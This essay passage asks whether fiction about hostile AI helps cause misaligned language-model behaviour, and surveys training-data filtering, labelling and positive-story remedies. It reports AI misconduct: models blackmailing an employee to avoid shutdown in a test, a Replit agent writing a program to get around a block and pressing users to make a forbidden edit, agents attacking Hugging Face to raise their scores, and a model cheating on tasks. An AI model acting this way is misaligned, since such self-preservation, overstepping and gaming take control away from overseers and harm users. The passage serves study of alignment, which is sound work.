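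### Other explanations for the blackmail

Good stories could reduce blackmail even if hostile stories didn't cause it, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues did not remove the hostile stories and run the test again. Hyperstition is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* suggests two other possible causes of the blackmail. The model may have taken on the role of a disgruntled employee after training on text about people blackmailing one another, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. One reader replied that the success of the good stories shows that the text a model is trained on early matters. This is fair, but it doesn't show that science fiction was the part of that text that mattered.

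Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI out of a model's training data but left in the human blackmailers, liars and usurpers. Misaligned answers still fell from 45 to 31 per cent, which is modest evidence that text about AI had an effect that text about people didn't. The remaining 31 per cent could come from human examples, from AI text that the filter missed or from guesswork by a small model.

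Rewards during training may shape an AI system's behavior more than the text it reads. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* notes that Claude seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, although few people writing online and even fewer fictional robots care about the subject. It also describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which fake documents claiming that Claude constantly cheated on its tasks made it cheat more. Even simple further training removed most of the effect.

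The AI Futures Project also describes an agent at the software company Replit that kept trying to edit a file after the company told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the edit. A model that had learned to finish tasks by any means might do this without having read about HAL. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem to have acted more to raise their score than to rebel.

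Kutasov and colleagues rejected rewards as the main cause of the blackmail, partly because reinforcement learning made their models behave better. But that training used exercises aimed at preventing harm, so it provides little evidence about the effects of rewards for writing code or completing long tasks.

The test may also have encouraged blackmail. The model learned that an employee planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, and the affair had little purpose in the plot unless somebody used it. One commenter compared such details to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown on stage must eventually go off. According to Fortune, Anthropic stressed that it had set up the tests to force the models to act. This explanation is compatible with the one about fiction, because a model can recognise a plot only if it has read some. It makes the high rates less alarming, since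 few real workplaces would offer such a clear opportunity for blackmail. But a real opportunity to seize power might also resemble a story, and a model might then behave as it did in the test.

A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer thought the whole idea was mistaken. He argued that fictional AIs often misbehave for the reason Omohundro gave, and that real AIs would have the same reason. If so, removing the stories would change little. The argument applies better to a future system that makes long plans than to a small model choosing between two answers.

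### Filters, labels and better stories

The simplest remedy is to remove text about hostile machines from the training data. Doing so barely affected the general abilities of the models that Tice and colleagues trained, but it improved their behaviour much less than adding good examples did. A filter also has to catch around 90 per cent of the bad examples to work, according to *Transformer*. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* favours removing Skynet but keeping serious arguments about why an AI might seek power, since a capable AI could work those out anyway. An AI could also learn the same lesson from accounts of the Spanish conquest of the Americas, which nobody proposes to remove.

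Protective takeovers would be especially hard to filter. A program looking for evil machines would easily find Archos but might miss Webmind, which is charming and cures cancer, though nobody can switch it off. Developers could instead label stories as good or bad and train the model to avoid behaving like the bad ones. Transformer explains that a model might then recognise unlabelled bad stories. Somebody would still have to decide how to label Robinson's ship, which saved its passengers by locking them in.

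Another remedy is to write fiction about better-behaved AI. According to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Aaron Silverbook received $5,000 to produce about five thousand novels in which AI goes well. His team also supplied stories for some of the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

A story is unlikely to work just because it is cheerful. In the documents that worked best, the AI often considers doing the wrong thing and decides against it, so the story needs a real temptation. Lem's Golem XIV declines to rule people, but it would be a poor model because it acts out of indifference to them rather than respect.

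### Whether writers should keep quiet

Safahi was joking when he asked people not to let AI read his page, but others make similar requests seriously. *Consider keeping your threat models private* proposes that people who think of a new way for AI to go wrong should tell only those who can act on it. Its author accepts that this would leave independent researchers less informed. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that websites try to keep such writing away from the programs that collect training data.

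The AI Futures Project replies that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean". It publishes takeover scenarios, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, but the arithmetic supports it. A novel of about 130,000 tokens would make up roughly one part in four million of the training text for each model in *Alignment Pretraining*. The bad examples in that experiment were equivalent to more than 40,000 novels, and they raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points. About a tenth as much text had a larger effect when it came at the end of training, but novelists can't choose when a company trains on their books.

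The group admits one possible exception. If its scenario turned out to be very accurate, an AI might recognise itself in the story, though few novels are likely to be that accurate.

Companies choose what text to train their models on and how to train them afterwards, so the responsibility is mainly theirs. Čapek could hardly have known in 1920 that anyone would train an AI on his writing about robots. The AI Futures Project compares relying on writers' silence to getting into a self-driving car that takes its destination from everything people have ever written, and then begging people not to mention Death Valley. Developers can also address the problem without anyone having to stop writing. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by adding new text, without removing the old stories.
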